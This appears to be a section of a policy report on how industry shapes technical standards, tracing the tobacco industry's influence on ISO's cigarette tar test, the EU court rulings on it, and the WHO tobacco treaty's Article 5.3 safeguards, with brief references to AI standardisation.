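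ISO's most ambitious attempt to balance the interests in a committee was ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. ISO divided the participants into six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group for researchers, consultants and others. Each country could appoint up to six experts, and ISO asked for one from each group. It also paired leaders from richer and poorer countries. The working group had a Brazilian chair and a Swedish vice-chair.

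By the end, the working group was large for a standards committee, with about 450 experts from 99 countries and others from some 40 international organisations. Its design gave trade unions and consumer groups a place. However, the paired leadership balanced countries rather than interests, and the chair, Jorge Cajazeira, worked for a Brazilian pulp and paper company.

It is hard to tell how much the six groups changed the text. ISO had decided before drafting began that the document would contain only guidance and would not be used to certify companies, so companies had less to lose than they would from a standard that could keep a product off the market. ISO had also agreed with the International Labour Organization that the text would be consistent with international labour standards, so strong wording on labour rights could come more from that agreement than from the union seats. Hahn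 and Weidtmann's 2016 article on ISO 26000 examines the legitimacy of the process, which is separate from its effect on particular clauses.

### Reserving decisions for national bodies

Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023, restricts corporate votes on standards that the European Commission requests. Only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, whether to start the work it requires, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

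The main target was ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, where companies join directly and larger ones can have more votes. CEN and CENELEC had less to change because their members are national bodies. CEN revised its voting policy in May 2023 and now counts votes on a Commission request twice, once among all its members and once among those in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

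The second count has not yet changed an outcome at CEN, because every request its technical board has voted on under this system passed both counts. In 2025 CEN accepted all 13 requests it received, including the revised one on AI. The more important effect may be on companies that would otherwise have voted on such decisions at ETSI. At both bodies, the regulation governs the beginning and end of the process and leaves the drafting to the same experts as before.

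### Paying for other participants

A reserved seat is of little use to a group that can't afford to send anyone. The EU therefore funds four organisations to represent consumers, small businesses, the environment and workers in standardisation. The table shows each organisation's average annual funding, as reported by the European Commission, and the number of groups open to it in 2025, as counted by CEN.

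| Organisation | Interest | Average EU funding per year | CEN groups open to it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | 212 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 236 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 |

The four together receive about €4.2 million. If ANEC spread its grant evenly over the CEN groups open to it, it would have less than €6,400 a year for each, and the grant also has to pay for its work elsewhere. On the same basis, ECOS would have about €3,500. No organisation would divide its money this way, but with so little available per group, each has to choose its committees carefully. According to the Commission, ECOS seems to follow the work of JTC 21 without taking an active part in technical discussions. ANEC is much more active, and set up a task force on AI and consumers in 2025.

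EU funding seems to increase participation by the four organisations. The funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and the Commission reports that their technical work increased. The organisations still complain about the length and cost of the process, how standards bodies govern themselves, and a shortage of people with the right skills.

National arrangements vary even more. The British standards body, BSI, supports a network of 50 consumer representatives, with government money for their travel and training. Austrian law created an agency to represent consumers and people with disabilities in standards work. Bulgaria's national body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join, but the organisation declined because it could not afford to.

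ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also had the right since 2017 to give a formal opinion on CEN drafts, and Small Business Standards gained it in September 2024. CEN's technical bodies have committed to considering each opinion and replying, particularly if it is unfavourable, though an opinion isn't a vote. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, of which 38 were favourable, 15 unfavourable and 4 abstentions.

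Those 15 unfavourable opinions would be a good place to look for influence on the text. Each has a date and an author and responds to a particular draft, so a researcher with access to the next draft could check what changed. The count alone shows only that the organisations used their right.

### Do national votes control the people who draft?

Critics of the ISO and IEC model object that its best safeguards come too late. Individuals write the drafts that countries vote on, and no country's vote determines what those individuals write. By the time a national body sees a committee draft, the working group has usually settled the definitions, the structure and the test method. After consulting the people who run the project, the chair can even skip the committee stage and send the draft straight to the enquiry stage.

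National bodies can comment on an enquiry draft, but under the ISO/IEC rules their comments typically go back to the working group that wrote it. A national body may not vote yes on condition that the group accepts its changes, so it has to approve the draft as it stands or vote against it.

European practice moved further in this direction in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC responded to delays in AI standardisation by letting a small group of existing experts finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed AI standards to go to publication after a successful enquiry, without the usual separate final vote. There were good reasons to hurry, but the decision gave more of the work to fewer people and removed one of the chances for countries to reject a standard.

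Defenders of the model reply that drafters write with the vote in mind. A working group that ignores eight determined countries out of thirty may lose two years' work, so it has a strong incentive to compromise with them before the ballot. The committee must also respond to every comment, and must discuss the draft at a meeting if two participating members disagree with the chair's decision on how to proceed after an enquiry. National bodies choose the experts and can replace them.

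JTC 21's refusal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged gives this reply some support, but the national bodies don't deserve all the credit, because the Commission had also judged the text unsuitable.

Voting no works better against bad clauses than against missing ones. Eight countries can stop a draft that contains an absurd test. But if the draft leaves out scanned CVs, someone has to notice, write a workable clause and persuade the working group to add it. The countries most likely to have an expert who could write that clause are often the ones where the companies are based.

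The reply also holds only if national bodies are more independent of the industry than the drafters are. When corporate experts make up half or more of a national AI committee, as in the countries that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, the same companies can influence both the draft and the vote on it. ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, is the hardest test of that assumption.

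## How the tobacco industry shaped ISO's cigarette test

ISO's committee TC 126 has written its test methods for tobacco since 1968. In one test, a machine smokes a cigarette and a laboratory measures the tar. The EU uses the result to decide whether companies may sell that cigarette. For decades, tobacco companies employed most of the people on the committee and ran the research group that did its laboratory work. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies' letters and minutes, which became public after lawsuits in the United States in the late 1990s.

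### What the machine measures

In the ISO test, a machine draws a 35 ml puff from a cigarette once a minute, and a pad traps the particles in the smoke. Tar is the weight of those particles minus their water and nicotine.

Many cigarette filters have rings of tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine in ISO's test grips the cigarette at the end, which leaves the holes open, but smokers cover some of them with their lips and fingers. Smokers also tend to take larger or more frequent puffs when the smoke is diluted, which researchers call compensation. Canada therefore added a harsher test, known as Canadian Intense, with bigger puffs, shorter gaps between them and the holes blocked.

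| | ISO | Canadian Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Filter holes | Open | Blocked |
| Volume per minute | 35 × 1 = 35 ml | 55 × 2 = 110 ml |

The intense machine draws 3.1 times as much per minute as the ISO machine. The tar from a whole cigarette rises by less than that, because a cigarette contains a fixed amount of tobacco and heavier puffing burns it up sooner. If a cigarette lasts eight minutes in the ISO test and five in the intense one, the ISO machine takes 8 puffs (280 ml in total) and the intense machine takes 10 (550 ml). If the filter has no holes and the smoke is equally strong in both tests, the intense tar reading is about twice the ISO reading.

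If the manufacturer now adds holes that let in enough fresh air to fill 80 per cent of each ISO puff, only 56 ml of the 280 ml is smoke, so a cigarette that used to score 10 mg of tar scores 2 mg. With the holes blocked, it gives just under 20 mg, the same as before. This calculation is simplified, since filters catch less when smoke moves through them faster, but it shows how a company can cut its reading by four-fifths without reducing what a smoker who covers the holes can inhale. Firm A's test set of neatly typed CVs works in much the same way.

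The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested cigarettes with the filter holes covered in 2018. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on TabakNee, the website of the anti-smoking foundation that took the matter to court, puts emissions in actual use at two to three times the ISO readings on average. The EU's limits are 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette. If the estimate is right, a brand that just meets the tar limit in the ISO test would give off 20 to 30 mg of tar in actual use.

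DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) gave a much higher figure from the same tests, with tar at up to 26 times the official norm. That can't be right, because 26 times the 10 mg norm is 260 mg, and a cigarette holds well under a gram of tobacco. More plausibly, the figure compares a brand's tar reading with the holes covered to its own ISO reading, such as 26 mg against 1 mg.

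Like every machine test, the intense test doesn't reproduce how people smoke, but manufacturers can't lower its result by adding ventilation holes to the filter.

### How CORESTA's methods became ISO standards

CORESTA, the Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco, began in 1955 as an organisation of tobacco-industry chemists. Multinational companies and state tobacco monopolies dominated its membership. According to one internal description of TC 126, CORESTA did the science, ran comparisons between laboratories and submitted its recommended methods to be made into international standards. When TC 126 accepted a proposal that needed more study, it almost always sent the question to a CORESTA group.

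According to the same description, this procedure worked "extraordinarily well" for six ISO standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) lists the four standards that the EU's 2014 tobacco directive requires for measuring emissions. Three of them are among the six: ISO 4387 for tar, ISO 10315 for nicotine and ISO 8243 for the accuracy of the measurements.

In 1993 J. B. Boder, who worked in research at Philip Morris Europe, wrote to a senior manager, Manuel Bourlas, that the industry controlled both CORESTA and ISO. Boder estimated that industry made up about 80 per cent of TC 126, and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. Two years later, at the committee's plenary meeting in South Africa, only seven of the 52 people present gave a national standards body as their affiliation, apart from two from the secretariat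 at DIN.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. Boder's 80 per cent was one employee's estimate, in a letter written to recommend a strategy. The people in South Africa who didn't name a national body could have included someone from a government laboratory. Even an exact count would show only who took part.

What happened to particular drafts is better evidence. In April 1997 a CORESTA group noted that ISO would publish a method for measuring nicotine in indoor air with only editorial changes to the approved draft. The method was technically the same as CORESTA's recommended method 14, so ISO's comments and ballots had left the industry's text intact. This shows that the committee stage could add very little to what CORESTA had written, though it doesn't by itself make the method a bad one, since a committee of government chemists might have approved it too.

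National standards bodies sometimes disrupted CORESTA's plans. Shortly before a TC 126 meeting in October 1996, the British body submitted proposals on the smoking methods, and CORESTA's scientific commission recorded that government laboratories in particular were "eager to have their say". CORESTA decided to hold back its own revised methods until ISO had finished making amendments, to keep the two sets nearly identical. For roll-your-own cigarettes, it planned to settle the methods among its members before inviting government laboratories to help validate them, which would let those laboratories check how reliably a test worked but give them no say in what it measured.

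Philip Morris's plan for 1983 to 1988 also included directing the activities of ISO and the national standards committees "in the PM sense". The plan doesn't prove that the company succeeded, but if it did, the national votes were a weak check on the drafts. The committee's leadership wasn't much of a check either. Around 2000 its chair was P. I. Adams, a former employee of Imperial Tobacco who had reportedly invented a type of ventilated filter.

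### A lower reading from the same cigarette

A European directive of 1990 limited tar to 15 mg per cigarette. Marlboro cigarettes sold in Europe then contained about 15.5 mg by the tests in use. In a 1993 memo, Bourlas recalled that Philip Morris had anticipated the limit in 1988. Countries still used several different testing procedures, so the company formed a team covering 23 markets to standardise them. After three years' work, the new ISO method lowered results by about 1 mg at the 16 mg level. Marlboro now tested at about 14.5 mg, and Bourlas stressed that "no product change ever took place".

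The memo is unusually good evidence of influence on a standard because it connects a company's aim to a change in the method and a change in the result. However, Bourlas was writing inside the company and had good reason to make the strategy sound clever. There is also a good reason to harmonise tests, since a cigarette shouldn't pass in one country and fail in another just because the laboratories use different procedures. But harmonising didn't have to lower the readings, because the committee could have chosen the procedure that produced the highest ones.

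A milligram is also small compared with the effect of the filter holes, and the companies knew this early on. In the 1980s British American Tobacco (BAT) sold Barclay cigarettes as having 1 mg of tar. The filter had four air channels along its sides, which smokers' lips inevitably pressed partly shut. With the channels blocked, Barclay gave 5 mg. Philip Morris objected that the standard machine couldn't fairly measure such a filter. BAT replied that people got more smoke than the machine did from *all* ventilated cigarettes, so Barclay shouldn't be singled out.

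The two companies fought over this at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China between 1985 and 1988. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for channel filters without changing the measurements for conventional ones, and that Philip Morris would drop its litigation.

Rivalry between companies is supposed to protect a standards committee, and here it exposed a flaw that outsiders might have missed for years. But the rivals then fixed the test only for Barclay. BAT's argument was a good reason to change the test for every ventilated cigarette. That change would have hurt both companies, and smokers had no representative on the committee to argue for it.

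### The industry's reply

Public-health researchers published many of these documents in 2001. Baker (2014), an industry scientist, accused them of relying on "a few highly selective quotations" from company memos and ignoring the published science. The reply, *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, was submitted in September 2001 but posted online much later.

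Baker's best point is that the industry can't have invented the test just to suit itself, because a government agency chose much the same one first. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) specified the first standard smoking-machine method in 1966, and CORESTA published its own, similar method in 1969. Baker also gives an innocent account of the harmonised ISO method of 1991. National methods differed in details such as the length of the unsmoked butt, which changed tar results by about 10 per cent. CORESTA compared results from many laboratories, and ISO adopted a common method.

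That account and the Bourlas memo can both be true. The laboratories may have done careful work on a project that Philip Morris backed because a lower reading would keep Marlboro within the law.

Baker also argues that the test was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, never to predict what a person inhales, as the FTC had explained in 1967. The industry's critics agree that this was its purpose. According to Baker, public-health scientists called for lower-tar cigarettes, some health authorities used the machine readings to set limits, and the companies cooperated. Smokers who switched to these cigarettes compensated only partly, at least in the short term, so they took in less smoke.

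Governments bear some responsibility for turning a laboratory comparison into a legal limit, but the companies were involved too. A 1990 Philip Morris memo recommended getting ISO's smoking methods adopted in countries that didn't yet follow them, and warned that one draft provision could stop the company from advertising a cigarette as 1 mg. According to another document from that year, working through international bodies was easier because national authorities often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible organisation without changing it. Baker's history is a good defence against the charge that the industry made up the test, but it does much less to explain why the holes stayed open once companies knew what the holes did.

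### The Dutch case against the ISO method

In the summer of 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, to make sure that cigarettes met the EU's emission limits when people actually smoked them. They wanted the authority to test with the Canadian Intense method and order companies to withdraw any brand that failed. The NVWA refused, and the dispute went to the district court in Rotterdam, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

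The Court ruled in case C-160/20 on 22 February 2022 that the directive was valid and that its limits applied to measurements made with the ISO methods. It also considered whether the industry's role in TC 126 conflicted with Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. The Court held that Article 5.3 "does not prohibit all participation of the tobacco industry" in making and applying tobacco rules, so the companies' part in writing the ISO standards couldn't by itself invalidate the directive.

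This ruling was about participation. Someone who could prove that commercial interests had changed the method might have a stronger case, and the Bourlas memo is the kind of evidence they would need. They would still have to explain why that influence should matter after the EU's own legislature had chosen the standards. The Court also refused to judge the directive's validity on studies published after its adoption on 3 April 2014, which would exclude RIVM's tests from 2018.

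The foundation had more success with a different argument, that the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal. The Court held that unpublished standards couldn't bind the public generally, but did bind manufacturers, who could get them from national standards bodies. If the ISO methods didn't bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to look for a method suited to measuring emissions "when a cigarette is consumed as intended".

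On 4 November 2022 the Rotterdam court found strong indications that filter cigarettes on sale in the Netherlands might exceed the limits. It gave the NVWA six weeks to start ensuring compliance, according to DutchNews.nl, but left the European Commission to find a suitable method. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises the reasoning that the ISO method didn't bind the foundation, and that it conflicted with the directive because it took too little account of smokers blocking part of the filter.

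The NVWA appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists the Dutch health ministry's state secretary and companies in the Philip Morris, BAT and Japan Tobacco groups among the parties on the NVWA's side. *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing*, TabakNee's account of the March 2025 hearing, reports that the Netherlands wanted the directive's measurement method changed, even though it was defending the law as it stood.

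There is a reasonable argument for that position. A 10 mg limit means little without a specified test. When lawmakers set the limit and named ISO 4387 in the same directive, they allowed every cigarette that scores 10 mg or less on that test. Keeping the number but switching to a test that gives results two or three times higher would make the limit far stricter, and could take most filter cigarettes off the market. That may be good policy, but a court would have made it without the lawmakers.

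The Dutch appeal tribunal referred the case back to the EU Court of Justice as C-155/24, asking whether the foundation could still reject the ISO methods even though it had seen them. In September 2025 Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advises the Court, recommended a narrow reading of the 2022 judgment. According to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court*, this would let a national court turn to another method only if the manufacturers themselves had no access to the standards. But *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements*, from the French anti-smoking site Génération Sans Tabac, reports that Emiliou also thought an unpublished standard could not in principle be legally binding, which might call the directive's measurement rule itself into question.

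On 21 April 2026, the Court left the rule in place. It held that people who have had access to the official text of the ISO standards can't use the lack of publication to demand a different test. The foundation lost on this point because it had seen the standards. TabakNee notes that the foundation had consulted them at the Dutch standards body as part of the case.

TabakNee suggests that someone who hasn't seen the standards might have more success. The wording of the ruling makes this possible, but probably not for long, because the Court also held that everyone must have free access to the standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) adds that the public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property rights, and that the EU must pay to make the official text available.

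CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment the same day and pointed out that the Court hadn't ruled on whether copyright in standards exists. They presented the judgment as a decision on harmonised standards in general. But the tobacco directive makes the ISO methods compulsory, while harmonised standards for AI are formally voluntary, so it isn't obvious that the EU must now also pay for free copies of EN 18286.

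Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) concludes that, after the Court's ruling, campaigners can't use a method other than ISO's to get a product withdrawn, even one with better science behind it, and that national authorities also have less room to use one. Any change must come from the EU institutions, in particular the Commission, which can adapt the methods to scientific progress. The Dutch tribunal still has to give the final judgment. TabakNee expects it to follow the Court, and is putting its hopes in the coming revision of the directive.

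### A way around the committee

By the time the EU was preparing its 10 mg tar limit in 2000, health groups had told it that the ISO method was inadequate. The EU kept the method until someone developed a better one, because there was no other international standard.

The World Health Organization (WHO) created the Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet) in 2005 to provide alternatives. WHO coordinates the network, which includes government, university and independent laboratories. Several of these laboratories test a method before WHO publishes it as a standard operating procedure that any regulator can use. The first procedure, published in 2012, set out a smoking regime with the same puffs as Canadian Intense and the filter's ventilation holes blocked. Other procedures are for measuring nicotine, carbon monoxide and several cancer-causing substances in smoke, or nicotine and ammonia in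 the tobacco itself.

In *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017), scientists at two companies in the Imperial Brands group compared these procedures with the industry's. They found that the analytical principles were broadly similar but many details differed, including how laboratories prepare samples and set up the apparatus. They also complained that WHO's procedures covered too few kinds of tobacco product, so regulators might need more methods. Imperial had an interest in finding gaps, but this one matters because a regulator can't test a product for which it has no method.

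The similarity suggests that public laboratories could do the chemistry without CORESTA writing the text, although they had decades of published methods to learn from. The main disagreement was over how the machine should smoke, and commercial secrets aren't needed to know that smokers' lips can cover the ventilation holes in a filter.

RIVM belongs to TobLabNet, and the Dutch dispute shows both the use and the limits of such work. Measurements with the holes covered gave the foundation its evidence and helped persuade the Dutch authorities that the official test was inadequate. But they couldn't make any cigarette illegal, because the directive names only ISO methods. WHO's intense regime was available two years before the EU adopted the directive in 2014, though the method for measuring nicotine and carbon monoxide under that regime came later.

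ISO eventually published its own intense smoking regime, ISO 20778, in 2018, also with 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds and blocked ventilation holes. WHO's work may have pushed TC 126 to do this, and the timing fits. But Canada had been using such a test since around 2000, and companies needed a common method for markets that required such a test. Without the committee's records, it is hard to say which mattered more.

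The committee has also let in more of its critics. ISO now lists WHO and the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition of groups that support the tobacco treaty, as non-voting liaison organisations with full access to TC 126's work. CORESTA and associations of rolling-paper and smoking-tobacco manufacturers have the same status. DIN still runs the secretariat, and the committee has moved on to heated tobacco, vapes and nicotine pouches, for which regulators will also need tests. For cigarettes, ISO kept the old regime alongside the new one, and the EU still uses the old one to determine which brands meet its limits.

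## The case for shutting the industry out: Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

A balanced committee can only work if all its members could accept the same text. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, is based on the view that no text could be acceptable to both a tobacco company and a health ministry. Under the article, governments that join the treaty "shall act to protect" their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, describe the treaty as the only one of its kind that explicitly tries to manage the risks posed by a particular industry.

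In 2008 the treaty's members agreed on how to apply the article. WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. Officials should therefore deal with tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them.

### Why governments gave up on balance for tobacco

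Tobacco companies' interests conflict with health policy because their product is addictive and kills people who use it as intended. Health ministries want people to stop buying tobacco, and a cigarette company can't help with that without shrinking its own business. A carmaker, by contrast, can fit seat belts and sell as many cars as before.

The industry's conduct also mattered. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, had already passed a resolution about an expert committee's findings from the companies' released documents. According to the resolution, the companies had deliberately tried for years to undermine governments' and WHO's work against smoking. Philip Morris's internal letters about ISO's committee TC 126 are a small example of the same approach.

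These arguments support different rules. If misconduct were the only problem, governments could readmit companies that behaved well. But even an honest cigarette company loses money when people quit, so good behaviour can't remove the conflict over the product. The record of misconduct is a reason to distrust the industry's information and intermediaries, so the guidelines also cover people and organisations that work to further its interests. Excluding an industry whose product does not harm people in normal use, such as AI, would require a different argument.

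Even for tobacco, the premise is less convincing for laboratory work than for taxes and advertising bans, which directly affect how much people smoke. A company and a health ministry may both want two laboratories to get the same nicotine reading from the same cigarette. But defenders of the guidelines can point to the tar test, where the choice between laboratory procedures helped keep Marlboro under a legal limit.

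### The guidelines as working rules

The guidelines contain three principles besides the irreconcilable conflict. Governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry, require the same of the industry, and give it no incentives to set up or run its business. Eight recommendations, divided into 34 more detailed ones, turn these principles into rules for officials.

An official who needs to meet a tobacco company, for example to explain a new labelling law, should hold the meeting in public where possible, announce it and publish a record. Governments should also teach their departments and the public about the harm tobacco does and the industry's tactics, including front groups.

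Governments should reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with the tobacco industry. They should not accept an industry code of conduct in place of a law, or the industry's help in drafting tobacco legislation or policy. Read strictly, these recommendations would stop a government from adopting the "precooked" solutions that a company document praised in 1990. However, the EU Court of Justice has held that Article 5.3 itself does not prohibit all industry participation.

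The longest recommendation is about conflicts of interest. Under it, nobody who works for the industry, or for an organisation furthering its interests, should sit on a government committee or advisory group that sets or carries out tobacco or public health policy. Officials should declare and give up any direct interest in the industry, and refuse its gifts, payments and services. Applicants for relevant public posts should declare any past work for the industry, and officials who have worked on tobacco policy should tell their institution if they plan to join a tobacco company within a set period after leaving. The guidelines do not recommend banning such moves. Governments should also prohibit the industry's political donations or require their full disclosure.

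Under the guidelines, governments should still require tobacco companies to report regularly on production, market share, marketing, revenue, lobbying and philanthropy, and should penalise false or misleading answers. The guidelines therefore exclude companies from drafting and deciding policy but leave them a controlled way to supply evidence.

Under the remaining recommendations, governments should not endorse the industry's charitable projects, accept its contributions or give it tax breaks. They should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other and keep its management separate from tobacco policymaking. Governments can have a large financial stake of their own. According to *‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’*, a study of Ethiopia, Japan Tobacco International agreed in 2016 and 2017 to pay a total of $944 million for 70 per cent of the country's former state monopoly.

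### What is binding and what is advice

Article 5.3 is binding, but its guidelines are not. The article obliges governments to act but lets them decide how, and the phrase "in accordance with national law" gives them further discretion. The guidelines encourage governments to follow the recommendations "to the extent possible", and leave enforcement to each country's courts, complaint procedures and staff rules. They also raise the possibility of a separate protocol to Article 5.3, which would need new negotiations.

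Fooks, Smith and colleagues, in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (2017), think the guidelines carry more legal weight than the word "encouraged" suggests. They seem right that, under the general law of treaties, governments should take the guidelines into account when interpreting Article 5.3, because the treaty's members adopted them together. They also suggest that adopting all the recommendations is arguably the minimum the article requires. This is harder to reconcile with the wording, and by their own figures it would put almost every country in breach.

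### Declarations of interest at the treaty's conferences

The treaty's governing body is the Conference of the Parties (COP), where member governments usually meet every two years. Under the guidelines, governments should not put anyone from the industry on their delegations, including employees of state-owned tobacco companies, but it has been difficult to check whether they comply.

In November 2016, at the seventh session (COP7) in Delhi, governments disagreed over whether to screen each other's delegates, turn some of them away or ask them to sign declarations, and they made no decision.

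The Bureau, the officers elected to run the conference between sessions, then drafted a compromise, set out in WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018). Delegates would declare on a form that they had not worked for the industry, or for anyone furthering its interests, in the past five years. They would also declare that they had never had a professional relationship with a tobacco manufacturer, wholesaler or importer, or received its funding. Contacts that officials need for public health policy would not count. The form does not mention owning shares in tobacco companies.

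COP8 adopted a modified version in October 2018. WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference* (2019) explains that when governments name their delegates, they must state that they have observed Article 5.3 and kept in mind the advice against nominating industry people. Governments do not have to use the form itself.

| Participant | Vote | Declaration under the 2018 rules |
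|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Yes | Government must state that it observed Article 5.3; form optional |
| Intergovernmental organisations | No | Form optional |
| Non-governmental organisations | No | Form compulsory, covering every delegate |
| Public and media | No | Compulsory statement about industry funding and ties |

The strictest rules therefore apply to people without a vote, while voting governments vouch for themselves. Devex's *At anti tobacco conference a race to beat industry tactics*, a news report from COP8, called the voluntary form a loophole. Stella Bialous, a tobacco researcher, replied that more transparency about who was in the room would still help. The voluntary form may also have been all that countries could agree on, given the deadlock in Delhi. Members of the Bureau, however, must declare their interests and follow a code of conduct.

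The rules allow the conference to turn organisations down. For COP11, held in Geneva in November 2025, eight non-governmental organisations applied to become observers, and the Bureau recommended rejecting seven of them, according to WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025). The report lists the possible grounds for all seven together, including working in only one country and having no tobacco control activities, so the recommendation isn't evidence that all seven were front groups.

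Government delegations are harder to police because a declaration of interests can do little about a government that has decided to support its tobacco industry. An official who has never worked for a tobacco company or taken its money can sign the form honestly and still argue for the tobacco growers in her region. VERA Files reported on the Philippine delegation in *Tobacco industry friendly officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*. At the end of the conference, Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, attributed the lack of agreement partly to the industry and partly to political stand-offs between countries.

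### How much of the advice governments follow

Fooks and colleagues checked the laws, codes and official reports of 155 countries, up to January 2015, against 24 of the 34 detailed recommendations. They counted a recommendation as carried out even if a country had done so only in part. On average, countries had carried out 16 per cent of the recommendations, or about four of the 24. Only eight countries had carried out more than half. In every region, most countries had no rule covering meetings between officials and the industry. The share without one ranged from 59 per cent in the Americas to 89 per cent in Africa.

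Some of the points had little to do with the treaty, because many countries earned them through general anti-corruption laws, which often had large gaps. For example, 61 countries had general rules against gifts to officials, but only three had rules specifically about gifts from the tobacco industry. Turkey's general rules allowed gifts worth up to ten times a minister's salary.

The study could also have missed some compliance, because only 15 of the 104 governments the researchers emailed replied, and informal practices rarely appear in documents. For example, it might not count a health ministry that never meets tobacco companies as complying. Still, these gaps would have to be very large for compliance to be widespread, given the 16 per cent figure.

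Progress since then is hard to measure. In the 2017 study, 104 of 155 countries had reported taking some action under Article 5.3. By 2025, 102 countries reported at least one measure, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3* (2026), a study of Indian states. The two counts may not cover the same countries or use the same criteria, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

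Campaigners produced the most recent international comparison. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) ranked 100 countries by scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more interference. Civil society groups in each country answer 20 questions using public information. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation support the organisation that produces the index. Brunei had the best score, 14, and the Dominican Republic the worst, 98. Of the 90 countries also covered by the previous edition, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same.

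People who campaign against the industry may be quick to see interference, but they also know where to look for it. Relying on public information is a more awkward problem. The University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) explains that a higher score means researchers have found more evidence of interference. A government that publishes records of its meetings may give them more to find than one that does not. The index partly corrects for this by also giving countries worse scores for secrecy.

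It also combines the industry's behaviour with the government's rules. In the 2019 version, up to 25 of the 100 points depended on whether a government had preventive measures such as a code of conduct or a procedure for recording meetings. A country could improve its score by adopting such measures even if companies behaved as before, so a better total score is weak evidence that the rules reduced interference.

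Scores can also get worse in a country with good rules. Fooks and colleagues describe detailed Philippine rules on contact with the industry, which advise officials to avoid any "non-mediated exchanges". Yet the country's score worsened from 58 in 2021 to 60 in 2023 and 70 in 2025, according to SunStar's *Health Justice says tobacco industry interference worsening* (2025). The rules weren't enough to prevent this, though the score might have risen faster without them.

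### Do countries with these rules have stronger tobacco laws?

*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2019 index scores of 30 countries with WHO's ratings of their tobacco policies, such as smoke-free places, health warnings and advertising bans. The researchers left taxes out of the total policy score, which could range from 6 to 29.

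Countries that scored 10 points worse on the index scored about 0.9 points lower on the policy scale. If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time (P = 0.035). But a table in the same paper gives a difference of about 0.55 points, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.125). A larger comparison, of 72 countries, found a difference of about 0.8 points, with stronger statistical evidence (P = 0.004).

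The part of the index on preventive measures comes closest to testing Article 5.3. Countries that scored 10 points worse on it, meaning they had fewer safeguards, scored 2.4 points lower on tobacco policy (P = 0.035). None of the index's other six parts had a statistically significant link to the overall policy score. Testing seven unrelated parts would produce at least one such result by chance about 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). The parts are probably related, so the exact figure would differ, but one significant result in seven is weak evidence.

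Even a solid correlation would not show that safeguards against the industry lead to strict tobacco laws. A government that wants to reduce smoking is likely to adopt both, so the two can go together even if the safeguards do nothing. A powerful industry could also prevent both. There was also little time for a new code of conduct to lead to a new law, because the index covered 2017 and 2018 and the policy ratings used surveys completed in 2018 and 2019.

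The study found no link between the index and tobacco taxes, although companies fight tax rises hard. Good governance also does not always come with a large fall in tobacco use. Brunei had the lowest interference score of the 30 countries, but the share of people using tobacco there fell only from 16.7 per cent in 2000 to 16.2 per cent in 2020.

A more convincing study would follow countries before and after they adopted safeguards and compare them with similar countries that did not. Nine countries had written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws by 2025, according to Assunta, so there are now some cases to study. In 2017, Fooks and colleagues called for research on whether strong implementation of Article 5.3 improves the rest of a country's tobacco control.

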